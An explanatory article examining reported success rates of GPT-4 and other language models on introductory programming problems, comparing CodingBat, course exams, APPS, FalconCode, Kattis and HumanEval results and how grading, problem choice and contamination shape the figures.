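# How well language models solve introductory programming problems, and what the near-perfect scores reported for GPT-4 show

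## What an introductory programming test asks of a model

An introductory programming problem is a short task from a first university programming course, which educators often call CS1. Students solve it with variables, conditions, loops, functions, strings and lists, usually in a few lines of code. Since 2021 researchers have given the same exercises and exam questions to language models and measured how often the models solve them. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2023 several teams reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved nearly all the problems they tried. Other teams used different problems or stricter grading and found much lower rates.

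### What first courses set

Many introductory courses assign a large number of small programming exercises, which a teacher or grading software checks. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes two Python exams from one such course. The easier questions required simple calculations, such as the sum of a series of simulated dice rolls. A harder one required students to return a sorted list of the keys that share the largest value in a dictionary, Python's table of keys and values.

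Weekly lab exercises are similar. In one exercise from George Washington University's *Iteration Exercises*, students get a function that should return True when the last digit of a number is 0 or 1, and they have to find out why it fails. The bug is in the condition `x % 10 == 0 or 1`. `x % 10` is the remainder when x is divided by 10, which is the last digit. But Python treats the 1 after "or" as a separate condition that is always true, so the function returns True for every number. Students upload their corrected file to a server and can resubmit as often as they like before the deadline.

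CodingBat, a free practice site by Nick Parlante, a computer science lecturer at Stanford, uses an even simpler format. Parlante leaves out realistic stories, keeps the problem statements short and aims for "as little ambiguity as I can manage". The problems are at the level of a first or second computer science course.

Exercises like these are good for testing language models for the same reasons they are good for large classes. Each task fits in a paragraph, and a machine can grade the answer by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for grading this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, OpenAI's first model built for writing code. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. But many different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that the resemblance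 scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

### One problem from statement to grade

One example is CodingBat's near_ten problem, which supplies a non-negative number, `num`, and asks for a function that will "return True if num is within 2 of a multiple of 10". A note explains the remainder operator with the example that `7 % 5` is 2. In the three examples that follow, 12 should give True, 17 False and 19 True.

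To test a model on this problem, a researcher has to present it as a prompt, the text that the model receives. Kiesler and Schiffner (2023), in *Large Language Models in Introductory Programming Education*, used the exact task description from CodingBat, which for near_ten consists of the request, the note and the examples. None of the descriptions contains an explicit request for program code, but GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 answered every one with a Python program.

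Numbers within 2 of a multiple of 10 end in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2, so a correct program only has to look at the last digit:

```python
def near_ten(num):
    return num % 10 <= 2 or num % 10 >= 8
```

Other correct programs look nothing like it. In the Python Forum thread *Near_ten*, Dixon (2019) asked for help with a solution that lists the five numbers from `num - 2` to `num + 2` and loops through them. The answer is True if any of them is a multiple of 10.

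Plausible wrong programs are just as easy to find. In a Stack Overflow thread of April 2019, *how do i simplify an overly broad if statement*, a user called PMende proposed a test equivalent to this:

```python
def near_ten(num):
    return abs(10 - num) <= 2
```

The function `abs` drops the minus sign from a number, so this program measures the distance from 10 itself. That fitted the task as the person asking had described it, which was to find numbers near 10. But it is wrong for CodingBat's problem. It correctly accepts 12 but rejects 19, which is 9 away from 10 but only 1 away from 20. PMende added a second version for "any multiple of 10", which takes the last digit first: `abs(10 - (num % 10)) <= 2`. This version accepts 19 but wrongly rejects 12 and 10, because their last digits, 2 and 0, are more than 2 away from 10.

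| Input | Required output | Correct program | Distance from 10 | Distance of last digit from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | True | True | True | **False** |
| 17 | False | False | False | False |
| 19 | True | True | **False** | True |

Each row of the table contains a test case, an input paired with the output a correct program must give. The program that measures distance from 10 fails the test case for 19. If the grader used only 12 and 17, that program would pass and the problem would count as solved. With only 17 and 19, PMende's second version would pass instead.

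An autograder checks a submitted program by running it on the test cases and returns a score, sometimes with feedback. CodingBat shows the result of each run next to the code and gives a green check mark to a program that runs correctly. Besides the test cases in its table, the site may run a few "other tests" whose inputs it does not show. Under the site's rules, Python programs should not print anything or import libraries, so a program with a sound method can still fail.

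GPT-3.5's first program for near_ten was wrong, but it wrote a correct one after Kiesler and Schiffner sent back the test cases that had failed. They attributed the error to an unclear task description. That seems generous, because although the wording leaves some doubt about whether a distance of exactly 2 counts, the example of 12 settles it. near_ten counts as a failure in a first-attempt rate, which is the share of problems whose first generated program passes every test case. It would have counted as solved in a study that allowed one round of feedback, and might have in one that reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes every test case.

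### Contamination and memorisation

A language model may score well on a programming test because its training data, which include much of the public web, contained the answers. A full score would then not show that the model can program, just as it would not for a student who had found the answers beforehand.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cutoff for the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data and adds that a small amount is more recent. Solutions to near_ten were public well before then, since Dixon was asking about them in December 2019. They are also easy to collect in bulk, because the GitHub repository *codingbat solutions* has a separate file for each problem, with the statement and examples at the top and a solution underneath. Kiesler and Schiffner warn that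 GitHub has solutions to all the CodingBat tasks and that the models may well have trained on them.

Contamination is the presence of a test problem, its solution or a close variant in a model's training data. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) distinguishes data that contain only the input from data that also contain its answer. A copy of CodingBat's nearTen page would be the first, milder kind, while a file from the GitHub repository would contain the solution as well. Close variants count as contamination because they can also raise scores. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, in which adding reworded test questions to the training data raised Llama 2's accuracy from around 50% to nearly 89%.

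Memorisation means reproducing a solution seen in training instead of working one out from the problem statement. It concerns how the model produced a particular answer, whereas contamination concerns only whether a file was in the training set. He and colleagues also treat memorisation as a behaviour of the model. They count a text as memorised if some prompt makes it highly probable, on average per token (a word or part of a word), and more probable by a set margin than any alternative continuation.

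For very short programs, neither the definition nor the output helps much in distinguishing memorisation from reasoning. Anyone who understands remainders might write the one-line solution to near_ten, so a model that works the answer out could produce the same characters as one that repeats a file from GitHub. A correct answer to a contaminated problem is therefore weak evidence of ability, but it does not prove memorisation either. Solutions to near_ten had been online for years, but whether or not they were in GPT-3.5's training data, its first answer was wrong.

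Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated these factors in a controlled experiment. They trained BERT, an early and much smaller language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with material from a test that requires assigning each sentence to one of five classes. They included some of the test sentences with their correct labels and left out a comparable set. They then trained the model on the task itself and compared its results on the two sets.

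When the labelled material appeared 200 times, BERT was about 60 percentage points better at filling in the hidden labels of sentences it had seen than of sentences it had not, and almost 40 points better at the final task. In another run, with 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, it was still 15 points better at filling in the labels but less than 1 point better at the final task, so it had retained some of the answers with almost no benefit to its score. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to programming tests, because a class label is far shorter than a program and BERT is far smaller than GPT-4. But the second run shows that a contaminated problem does not necessarily produce an inflated score.

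Contamination is harder to confirm or rule out for GPT-4, because OpenAI published no details of how it built the training data. Outsiders can establish that a solution was public before the training cutoff, which makes contamination possible, but they cannot search the training data for it.

### From Codex to the models of 2026

In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, the first of these models, by further training GPT models on Python code collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub contained many solutions to existing problems, which could have been in the training data. Allowed one program per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, and the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. Chen and colleagues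 expected a strong student at the end of an introductory course to do better than Codex.

Codex did rather well on actual course exams. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes a September 2021 test in which Codex was given every question from two Python exams, word for word. Its answers were graded with the same test cases and penalties as the students' answers. Codex scored 78.5% and 78.0%, which placed it 17th when ranked with the 71 students who had taken both exams.

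OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the public access to GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. On HumanEval, OpenAI reported 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. Most of the studies that reported near-perfect scores date from the months after GPT-4's release, and the model they tested is now more than three years old.

Researchers have also tested newer models on harder courses. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) tested five systems, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu that students can take only after an introductory Python course. All five scored above the student average on tests and exam questions in Estonian, but they occasionally wrote code that would not compile and made mistakes with interfaces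 and abstract classes, two of the more advanced ideas in the course. By December 2026, developers had released much stronger models than these five.

The claim is that GPT-4, in 2023, could solve nearly all introductory programming problems. Kiesler and Schiffner found that it solved 68 of 72 CodingBat problems at the first attempt, and when the two Python exams were repeated with GPT-4, only three of the 71 students beat it overall. Whether such results support such a general claim depends on which problems the researchers used, how they graded the programs, and whether GPT-4 had seen the problems or their solutions before. The choice of problems matters because the same model solved only two thirds of HumanEval. Grading matters because scores depend on what the test cases covered and whether the model had a chance to repair its mistakes.

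## The figures behind the claim that GPT-4 solves nearly everything

Much of the evidence on GPT-4 goes back to the Codex exam test of September 2021. A working group repeated that test with GPT-4 in July 2023, at about the time Kiesler and Schiffner tried the model on CodingBat. GPT-4's success rate in these results can be put anywhere from 57% to 100%, depending on what counts as solving a problem.

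### Codex on two real exams

Finnie-Ansley and colleagues published the Codex test in January 2022 as *The Robots Are Coming*. *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes that paper as the first on how well language models solve introductory programming exercises. The two exams had 23 questions in total. Codex earned 15.7 of 20 marks (78.5%) on one and 19.5 of 25 (78.0%) on the other, which placed it 17th among the 71 students.

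These percentages are exam marks, which can differ from the share of problems solved because each question had its own weight and incorrect submissions lost marks. On an imaginary exam with ten equal questions, a student could get 80% by solving eight on the first try and never solving the other two, or by solving all ten but losing a fifth of the marks to penalties. *A systematic review of research on large language models for computer programming* (2025) does not make this distinction and reports that Codex solved "around 80%" of past exam problems.

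Before grading, the researchers corrected trivial formatting errors in Codex's output, such as a missing comma or full stop. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* explains that a student using Codex in an exam would do the same. These corrections are reasonable for testing whether someone who cannot program could pass with Codex's help, which is one of the questions the article raises, but less so for supporting a claim about what the model can do unaided.

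Codex did poorly on two kinds of question. Some questions banned a language feature, such as `split()`, which cuts a text into words, and Codex often used the feature anyway. Others asked for patterns of printed characters, such as geometric shapes. Codex had particular trouble with these when it had to infer the requirements from examples.

The researchers also tried Codex on the Rainfall problem, a much-studied exercise in which a program must average the values in a collection. They took seven variants of the problem description, generated 50 programs for each and ran all 350 programs on ten test cases. The average score was close to 50%. Many of the failures came from collections without any valid values, where a program that doesn't check for that case will divide by zero and crash.

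The 50% appears to be an average over all 3,500 runs, so it does not mean that half the programs were correct. A program that mishandles only the empty collection could pass nine of its ten test cases and count as 90% correct in the average, but it would count as a failure in a first-attempt rate.

### The 72 CodingBat tasks

Kiesler and Schiffner tested each model's first attempt at all 72 Python tasks on CodingBat, using the site's own tests. GPT-4 solved 68 (94.4%) and GPT-3.5 solved 69 (95.8%). The two models failed on entirely different tasks.

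| Model | Failed task | Cause, according to Kiesler and Schiffner | Follow-up that led to a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | make_chocolate | Ambiguous description | Failed test cases |
| GPT-4 | count_hi | Ambiguous description | Failed test cases |
| GPT-4 | count_code | Imported a library | Request to avoid imports |
| GPT-4 | centered_average | Imported a library | Request to avoid imports |
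| GPT-3.5 | make_tags | Needed an additional method | Request for code that compiles |
| GPT-3.5 | near_ten | Unclear description | Failed test cases |
| GPT-3.5 | make_bricks | Unclear description | Failed test cases, repeated three times |

Two of GPT-4's four failures had little to do with programming ability, because the prompts contained only the individual task description and not CodingBat's general ban on imports. If the two rejected programs were otherwise correct, which Kiesler and Schiffner do not report, GPT-4 would have solved 70 tasks, or 97%, on a site without that rule. The failures involving ambiguous descriptions are harder to assess, because the paper does not include the failed programs.

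GPT-4 solved 15 of the 19 tasks in the site's more advanced areas for logic, strings and lists, and all 53 of the others. It might therefore have scored lower on a test with a larger share of the harder tasks. But GPT-3.5 solved 18 of the same 19, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

GPT-4 corrected each of its four incorrect programs after a single follow-up message. With one round of feedback, GPT-4 would have scored 72 out of 72 and GPT-3.5 would have scored 71.

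With so few failures, chance has a large effect on the percentages. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a success rate p on n tasks, a standard formula known as the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. GPT-4 solved 68 of the 72 tasks, which gives an interval from about 87% to 98%. GPT-3.5 solved 69, which gives an interval from about 88% to 99%. These ranges are nearly the same, so the extra task GPT-3.5 solved is no evidence that it was better at programming.

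Comparing the models task by task leads to the same conclusion. Both models solved the same 65 of the 72 tasks. Of the remaining seven, GPT-3.5 alone solved four and GPT-4 alone solved three. Kiesler and Schiffner doubt that other researchers would get the same answers, because ChatGPT's replies vary randomly.

The intervals also show that 72 tasks are too few to estimate a rate close to 100% precisely. Even a perfect score would have been compatible with an underlying rate of 95%. The calculation also treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar ones. It does not account for the possibility that CodingBat is easier than a real course, or that the models had learned from the solutions available online.

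Results were somewhat lower for Java exercises on the same site, CodingBat. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Code Generation Capabilities of GPT-3.5 and Bard* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 wrote correct code for 90.6% of the problems, which is still within the interval from the Python tasks. It solved only five of the eight problems on functions that call themselves, one of the harder areas. Google's Bard solved 53.1% of the problems overall.

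### The Codex exams again, with GPT-4

Prather and colleagues obtained the original exam questions and test cases from Finnie-Ansley's team and used them to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. Including the seven Rainfall variants, there were 30 problems.

The group generated up to ten programs for each problem, stopping when one passed the tests or failed only because of a trivial formatting error. They fixed such errors by hand and counted the fix as another attempt. For example, if the first program failed only because of a missing full stop, they recorded the problem as solved on attempt "2*". A plain "2" means that the first program was wrong and the second passed.

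The group recorded the attempt on which each model solved each problem, and *The Robots Are Here* (2023), the final published version of the report, has the same list. Adding up the entries gives three different success rates for each model:

| Result on the 30 problems | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program passes untouched | 17 (57%) | 15 (50%) | 17 (57%) |
| First program passes, after formatting repair if needed | 27 (90%) | 23 (77%) | 20 (67%) |
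| Solved within ten attempts, including repairs | 29 (97%) | 28 (93%) | 24 (80%) |

GPT-4's success rate on the first attempt, with no repair, is the 57% in the top row, which is no better than Copilot's. It beats Copilot only when someone fixes the formatting, because ten of its first programs had no other fault. The group's example of such a fault comes from GPT-3.5, which printed "The sum is" and the number but left out the full stop that the tests expected.

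Six of GPT-4's ten formatting errors were in the Rainfall variants, some of which had rather vague descriptions, according to Prather and colleagues. On the 23 exam questions alone, GPT-4 solved 16 (70%) with its output unchanged, 20 (87%) after formatting errors were corrected, and 22 (96%) within ten attempts.

Formatting probably explains much of the gap between 57% here and 94% on CodingBat, where programs print nothing and so can't make formatting errors in their output. Ignoring formatting errors, GPT-4 solves 90% of the 30 problems, with an interval from about 74% to 97%, which overlaps with most of the CodingBat interval. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since seven of the 30 problems are versions of the same exercise.

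Only three of GPT-4's first programs had more serious faults. One was for a question that asked students to sort four numbers using only `min()` and `max()`, without lists, conditions or loops. Finding the smallest and largest numbers is easy, but finding the two in between requires a chain of comparisons. GPT-4 solved it with its third program and GPT-3.5 with its first, while all ten of Copilot's programs had logical flaws. GPT-4 solved another exam question with its second program.

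GPT-4 failed to solve only one problem, the last question of the second exam. It required a function that takes a dictionary and draws a bar chart out of text characters, with the shape of the chart depending on the dictionary's values. GPT-3.5 and Copilot failed on it too. Many of Copilot's programs were incomplete and would not run, and many others drew the same chart whatever the input. Codex had also struggled with printed patterns two years earlier.

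GPT-4 solved all seven Rainfall variants, six of them after a formatting repair. This result can't be compared directly with Codex's 50%, because the two were scored differently, although *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes the replication as done "under identical conditions". Finnie-Ansley's team averaged the scores of 50 programs per variant, while Prather and colleagues stopped at the first success in up to ten attempts, which is far more lenient. If each program has a 50% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

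GPT-4 seems to have followed the instructions for one variant more closely than the other two models did. In that variant, a day with negative rainfall counts as a day with zero rainfall. For readings of 4, −2 and 3, the correct average is 7 divided by 3, or about 2.3. All ten of GPT-3.5's programs ignored the negative day, which would give 7 divided by 2, or 3.5. Copilot made the same mistake. GPT-4's first program was correct apart from its formatting.

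Graded like a student, GPT-4 scored 99.5% on the first exam and 94.4% on the second, which matches its CodingBat rate by coincidence. On the first exam, only seven of its eleven initial programs (64%) passed unchanged. Three others needed formatting repairs, and the sorting question took three attempts. GPT-4 lost only 0.1 of the 20 marks for all of this, so an exam mark close to 100% does not mean that nearly all its programs passed on the first attempt.

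Small uncorrected errors still have a large effect on the scores of newer models. Lepp and Kaimre graded only the first response and gave zero to any program that did not compile. Five systems each wrote six Java programs, with up to 16 marks per program. Of these 30 programs, 18 earned full marks and another ten earned at least 15. The remaining two got zero because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had left out an import statement and Copilot had made a mistake with quotation marks. With those errors corrected, the programs would have earned 16 and 15.

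### Which figure supports which claim

Other researchers can easily drop these conditions when they cite the results. Jacobs and Jaschke (2024), in *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*, write that GPT-4's ability to solve introductory programming tasks is "already around 95%". Their only source for this general claim is Kiesler and Schiffner, who tested GPT-4 on tasks from one practice site, CodingBat, and warned that the site offers only very small programs.

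Jacobs and Jaschke mention the figure to introduce a tutoring tool that uses GPT-4, but finding the mistakes in someone else's solution is a different task from solving the problem. They checked 137 pieces of GPT-4's feedback on students' programs for three tasks and found that 62% identified every actual error.

More careful wordings of the claim can each rest on one of the figures:

| Claim about GPT-4 in 2023 | Figure | Conditions |
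|---|---|---|
| It solved nearly all of CodingBat's Python tasks at the first attempt | 94.4% | Very small programs, with solutions available online |
| It solved most of the problems in the Codex study at the first attempt | 57%, or 70% of the exam questions alone | Output had to match exactly |
| Its first program was nearly always right apart from trivial formatting | 90% | A person repaired the output |
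| It could solve nearly all the problems in the Codex study | 97% | Up to ten attempts, formatting repairs, and tests to identify a correct program |
| It scored like one of the best students on two exams | 99.5% and 94.4% | Marks with penalties for wrong submissions; three of 71 students did better overall |

The difference between "solves" and "could solve" matters most to someone who has no test cases. A student with an autograder can keep asking for new programs until one passes, and the 97% is a fair guide to how often that would work. A student without an autograder has to choose a program without knowing whether it is correct, so the figures for the first program are more relevant.

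These results do not support the broader claim that GPT-4 solved nearly all introductory programming problems. They come from one practice site, two exams in one course and seven versions of a single exercise. The same working group measured much lower success rates on two larger collections. The results also do not show a clear advantage over GPT-3.5, which solved one more CodingBat task than GPT-4 and, within ten attempts, one fewer problem from the Codex study.

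## Choosing the problems: how scores differ between practice sites, contest sites and teaching collections

Prather and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on two collections much larger than the 30 problems from the Codex study. On APPS, whose problems come largely from programming contests, GPT-4 solved 62.9% of those labelled introductory. On FalconCode, a collection from real courses at the United States Air Force Academy, it scored 45.4%. Both figures are far below the 94.4% from CodingBat, because the APPS problems are harder and many FalconCode problems lacked files needed to solve them.

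### Contest problems with an introductory label

APPS, short for Automated Programming Progress Standard, contains 10,000 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from the websites Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. Each problem has a description with examples, test cases and solutions written by people, and is labelled introductory, interview or competition. In 2021, the best model they tested, GPT-Neo, passed almost 15% of the test cases for introductory problems.

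Prather and colleagues ran GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on nearly 5,000 of the problems in September 2023. Each model wrote one program per problem. A program counted as a solution only if it passed all the test cases they ran, up to 25.

| Label | Problems | Solved by GPT-3.5 | Solved by GPT-4 | Average share of test cases GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 974 | 44.5% | 62.9% | 72.2% |
| Interview | 2,972 | 18.7% | 35.8% | 52.9% |
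| Competition | 1,000 | 5.2% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| All | 4,946 | 21.0% | 36.1% | 51.5% |

With 974 problems, chance has little effect on the result. The 95% interval for GPT-4's introductory score runs from about 60% to 66%, while the interval for CodingBat starts at 87%.

"Introductory" here means easy for people who enter programming contests. An experienced instructor in the working group read a sample of 200 APPS problems and would not have used many of them in any course. A beginner could understand these problems, write a sensible program and still fail. For example, some involve floating-point error, the tiny inaccuracy in how computers store decimal fractions. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, which a grader that compares text exactly will reject if it expects 0.3. Others require a fast way to search a long text for a pattern. The obvious method, comparing the pattern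 with the text at every position, gives the right answer but can be slow, and the group failed any program that took more than five seconds on a test case.

The last column of the table gives some idea of how GPT-4 failed. Its programs for introductory problems passed 72.2% of their test cases on average. Fully correct programs account for 62.9 points of that, so the remaining 37.1% of programs passed only about a quarter of their test cases. A program that overlooks one special case would usually pass more. The low figure could come from wrong methods or from mistakes in the output format, which can make a program fail every test. The group checked failures by hand only for a sample of 100 interview-level problems, so it is unclear how common each cause was among the introductory ones.

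APPS also shows a clear difference between the two models, which CodingBat did not. GPT-4 solved 18 percentage points more of the introductory problems than GPT-3.5, and about twice as many of the harder ones. A difference that large cannot appear on a test where both models score around 95%.

OpenAI found a similar pattern on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 problems labelled easy (76%), 21 of 80 labelled medium (26%) and 3 of 45 labelled hard (7%). GPT-3.5 solved 12 easy problems, 8 medium and no hard ones. Because the easy sample is small, the confidence interval for GPT-4's score on it is wide, from about 61% to 86%. This interval includes the APPS score but is entirely below the CodingBat interval.

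GPT-4 did even worse on Codeforces, one of the sites that supplied problems for APPS. OpenAI simulated its entry in ten recent contests, each with roughly six problems, and allowed ten attempts per problem. GPT-4 earned a rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants.

Scores can differ between tests even when the problems come from the same site and have the same difficulty label. Krüger and Gref (2023), in *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, cite a test by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 solved 45% of 50 easy LeetCode problems, compared with 29% in OpenAI's test. With samples this small, that gap could be due to chance. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap on hard problems, where GPT-3.5 solved 10 of 21 in Nikolaidis's test and none of 45 in OpenAI's. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as the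 problems chosen, the programming language or the number of attempts.

### Why GPT-3.5 solved only 19 of 127 Kattis problems

The score for a whole collection is an average of the scores at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of problems at that level. If w is a level's share of the problems and p is the success rate there, then:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

GPT-4's overall score on APPS is 36.1%, the average of its scores on introductory, interview and competition problems, weighted by each group's share of the total (0.197 × 62.9% + 0.601 × 35.8% + 0.202 × 10.8%). Introductory problems make up only a fifth of the total, so the overall score mostly reflects GPT-4's results on the other two groups.

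The most discouraging figure from 2023, which has the same weakness, comes from *Kattis vs. ChatGPT*. Dunder, Lundborg and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 127 problems from Kattis, a system that grades submissions in contests and university programming courses. GPT-3.5 solved 19 (15%), and Dunder and colleagues concluded that students had limited scope for using ChatGPT to pass introductory courses.

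Their study was about introductory programming, but they drew the problems from Kattis at large rather than from a particular course's assignments. They selected problems at random while aiming for an even distribution over difficulty levels from 1 to 10. Kattis calculates these levels from its users' results, giving low numbers to problems that many people solve in a few attempts and high numbers to problems that many try but few solve. It classifies problems as easy only up to 2.7, so an even distribution consists mostly of medium and hard problems.

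Nearly all the problems GPT-3.5 solved were at the bottom of the difficulty scale. It solved ten problems at level 1, seven at level 2 and two at level 4, but none rated above 4.2.

Its success rate on the easy problems can only be estimated roughly. If the sample had been spread evenly across the ten difficulty levels, about 25 problems would have been at the two lowest levels, and 17 solutions would be a success rate of about two thirds. The actual sample was less even, with a standard deviation of 2 levels instead of 2.9, so the true rate could be well above or below two thirds.

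The 15% is much closer to GPT-3.5's result on all of APPS (21.0%) than to its result on the introductory part (44.5%). One would expect this from a sample in which most problems are not introductory.

The rejected programs give little reason to think strict grading caused the low score. Of the 108 failures, 83 gave a wrong answer, 16 crashed and 9 ran too long. Only 19 of the 108 passed any tests, and three of those passed at least half. Dunder and colleagues left out problems with many equations or figures, which were hard to copy into ChatGPT. Such problems were more common at the higher levels, so leaving them out probably made the sample easier, if anything.

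Dunder and colleagues noted that their result disagreed with GPT-3.5's score of 95.8% on CodingBat. The two results are compatible, because a model can solve nearly all very small exercises and still fail most contest problems.

### Course problems with missing files

FalconCode is more relevant to the claim about GPT-4 because instructors set its problems in real courses. It contains 661 Python problems from four courses and more than 1.5 million programs by over 2,000 students. The instructor who read the APPS sample also reviewed FalconCode and judged every problem suitable for an introductory course.

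After removing duplicates across courses, Prather and colleagues had 385 problems: 162 "skill" exercises of one to three lines, 214 "labs" of 10 to 50 lines and nine larger projects. GPT-4 wrote one program for each problem. Tests scored each program from 0 to 100, and GPT-4 averaged 45.4%.

Oddly, it did worse on the skill exercises (40.0%) than on the much longer labs (51.4%). The group then examined every problem on which GPT-4 had lost marks and recorded a reason:

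| Reason for lost marks | Problems | Kept in the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data file | 66 | No |
| Missing starter code | 65 | No |
| Missing instructions | 9 | No |
| Incorrect tests | 5 | No |
| No tests | 4 | No |
| Incorrect solution | 50 | Yes |
| Wrong program structure | 25 | Yes |
| Unexpected library | 3 | Yes |

In one skill exercise, students are given a list called `list_of_animals` and asked to print each item. The list was in a starter file that is not part of the released collection, so GPT-4 was not given its contents. The nine projects lacked even their instructions, which were in separate, unreleased PDF files, and GPT-4 scored zero on all nine.

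The group removed the 149 problems in the first five rows. On the other 236, GPT-4 averaged 74.1%. It now scored higher on the skill exercises (80.0%) than on the labs (71.0%), as one would expect since the exercises are shorter.

This cleaning was reasonable but one-sided, because the group looked for defects only in problems where GPT-4 had lost marks. A problem with a missing file or faulty tests stayed in the set if GPT-4 got full marks on it. The effect is probably small. If ten of the problems GPT-4 solved had such defects, removing them too would lower its share of fully solved problems from 67% to 65%.

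GPT-4 got full marks on 158 problems, which is 41% of the original 385 and 67% of the cleaned 236. These shares are better to compare with a first-attempt rate than the 45.4% and 74.1%, which include partial credit. The 67% is close to the 70% of Codex exam questions that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt without repairs, so strict grading of a single program gave nearly the same result on two sets of real course problems.

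Prather and colleagues then stopped penalizing the 28 programs that had the wrong structure or used an unexpected library, and reported a score of 86.8%. A typical structural error was a function that returned a value when the tests expected a program that asks for input and prints its answer. The 86.8% is best treated as an upper limit, because the group describes such programs as only "possibly correct". It is also slightly too high by their own counts, since full marks for all 28 would bring the average to 86.0% at most.

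This leniency toward GPT-4 is debatable. The group reused its prompt from APPS, which included explicit instructions to read data with input statements and not to define a function, so in the typical case GPT-4 did not follow an explicit instruction. But a student who noticed the problem could fix it in a minute or ask GPT-4 to fix it.

The other 50 programs, 21% of the cleaned set and 13% of all 385 problems, were wrong. The group regards many of these errors as superficial and concludes that GPT-4 produced a truly incorrect solution "most certainly in fewer than 5% of cases". For that to be true of the cleaned set, at least 39 of the 50 errors would have to be superficial. The group doesn't report how many were, so the 5% is only its impression. The only error it describes is a failure to round a result to one decimal place, which an example in the instructions had demonstrated. A student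 who made that mistake would fail the same test.

The same 385 programs can therefore support any figure from 41% to more than 95%, depending on which problems and which errors count.

### Practice sites and online courses under the same rules

The CodingBat and FalconCode results come from two studies that used different prompts and grading. Raihan, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *On the performance of large language models on introductory programming assignments*, tested the same models on both kinds of problem. Their collection, CSEPrompts 2.0, has 118 programming problems from CodingBat and four similar websites (LearnPython, Edabit, Python Principles and HackerRank). Another 101 come from online courses by Harvard, the University of Michigan and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each problem has at least five test cases, and a model's first program had to pass all of them.

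The strongest model in the study was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 as a successor to GPT-4. It solved 93.2% of the problems from the websites (110 of 118) and 83.2% of those from the courses (84 of 101). The labels on these results are inconsistent, but the totals show which is which, because neither percentage is possible with the other total.

For GPT-4o alone, the ten-point gap is uncertain, with an interval from roughly 1 to 19 points, but all eight models in the study did better on the website problems. Raihan and colleagues also ran the models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Seven of the eight models had their lowest score of the four on the course problems.

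One likely reason is the length of the problem statements. The course problems average 158 tokens, compared with 28 for the website problems. A longer statement usually contains more requirements, and a program that misses one of them fails. Raihan and colleagues suggest that the website problems are also more structured, while the course problems can be broader and more conceptual. They did not test these explanations separately.

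GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the website problems, no better than the 94.4% the older GPT-4 scored on CodingBat in 2023. The comparison is loose, because only 24 of the 118 website problems came from CodingBat. Still, exercises of this kind had been nearly too easy to show progress since GPT-3.5. The course problems left more room for improvement.

### HumanEval from 2023 to 2026

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval to test models, and it belongs to neither group. Each problem comes with everything needed to solve it. The working group's instructor judged all but two of the problems (98.8%) suitable for an introductory course.

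However, that category was broad. It included any problem that uses only Python's built-in types, such as strings, and needs no complex algorithm. When two instructors applied it to questions from a more advanced course that normally follows the introductory one, 83.3% also qualified. The 98.8% therefore shows that HumanEval needs little beyond first-course material, but not that a first course would set these problems.

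Even so, the 67.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it solved nearly everything. The version of the model may partly explain the difference. OpenAI ran HumanEval on the base model, before the further training that made it a chat assistant, whereas Kiesler and Schiffner used ChatGPT. But GPT-4 also failed some of the easier problems. OpenAI had sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's results from those of much smaller models. The predictions were fairly accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

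Scores have since risen. GPT-4o solved 90.3% of HumanEval in Raihan and colleagues' study. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports 95.7% (157 of the 164 problems) for GPT-5 with a plain prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 68.3% under the same conditions, 20 points more than in OpenAI's report. A different model version or test procedure can therefore change a score about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did in 2023.

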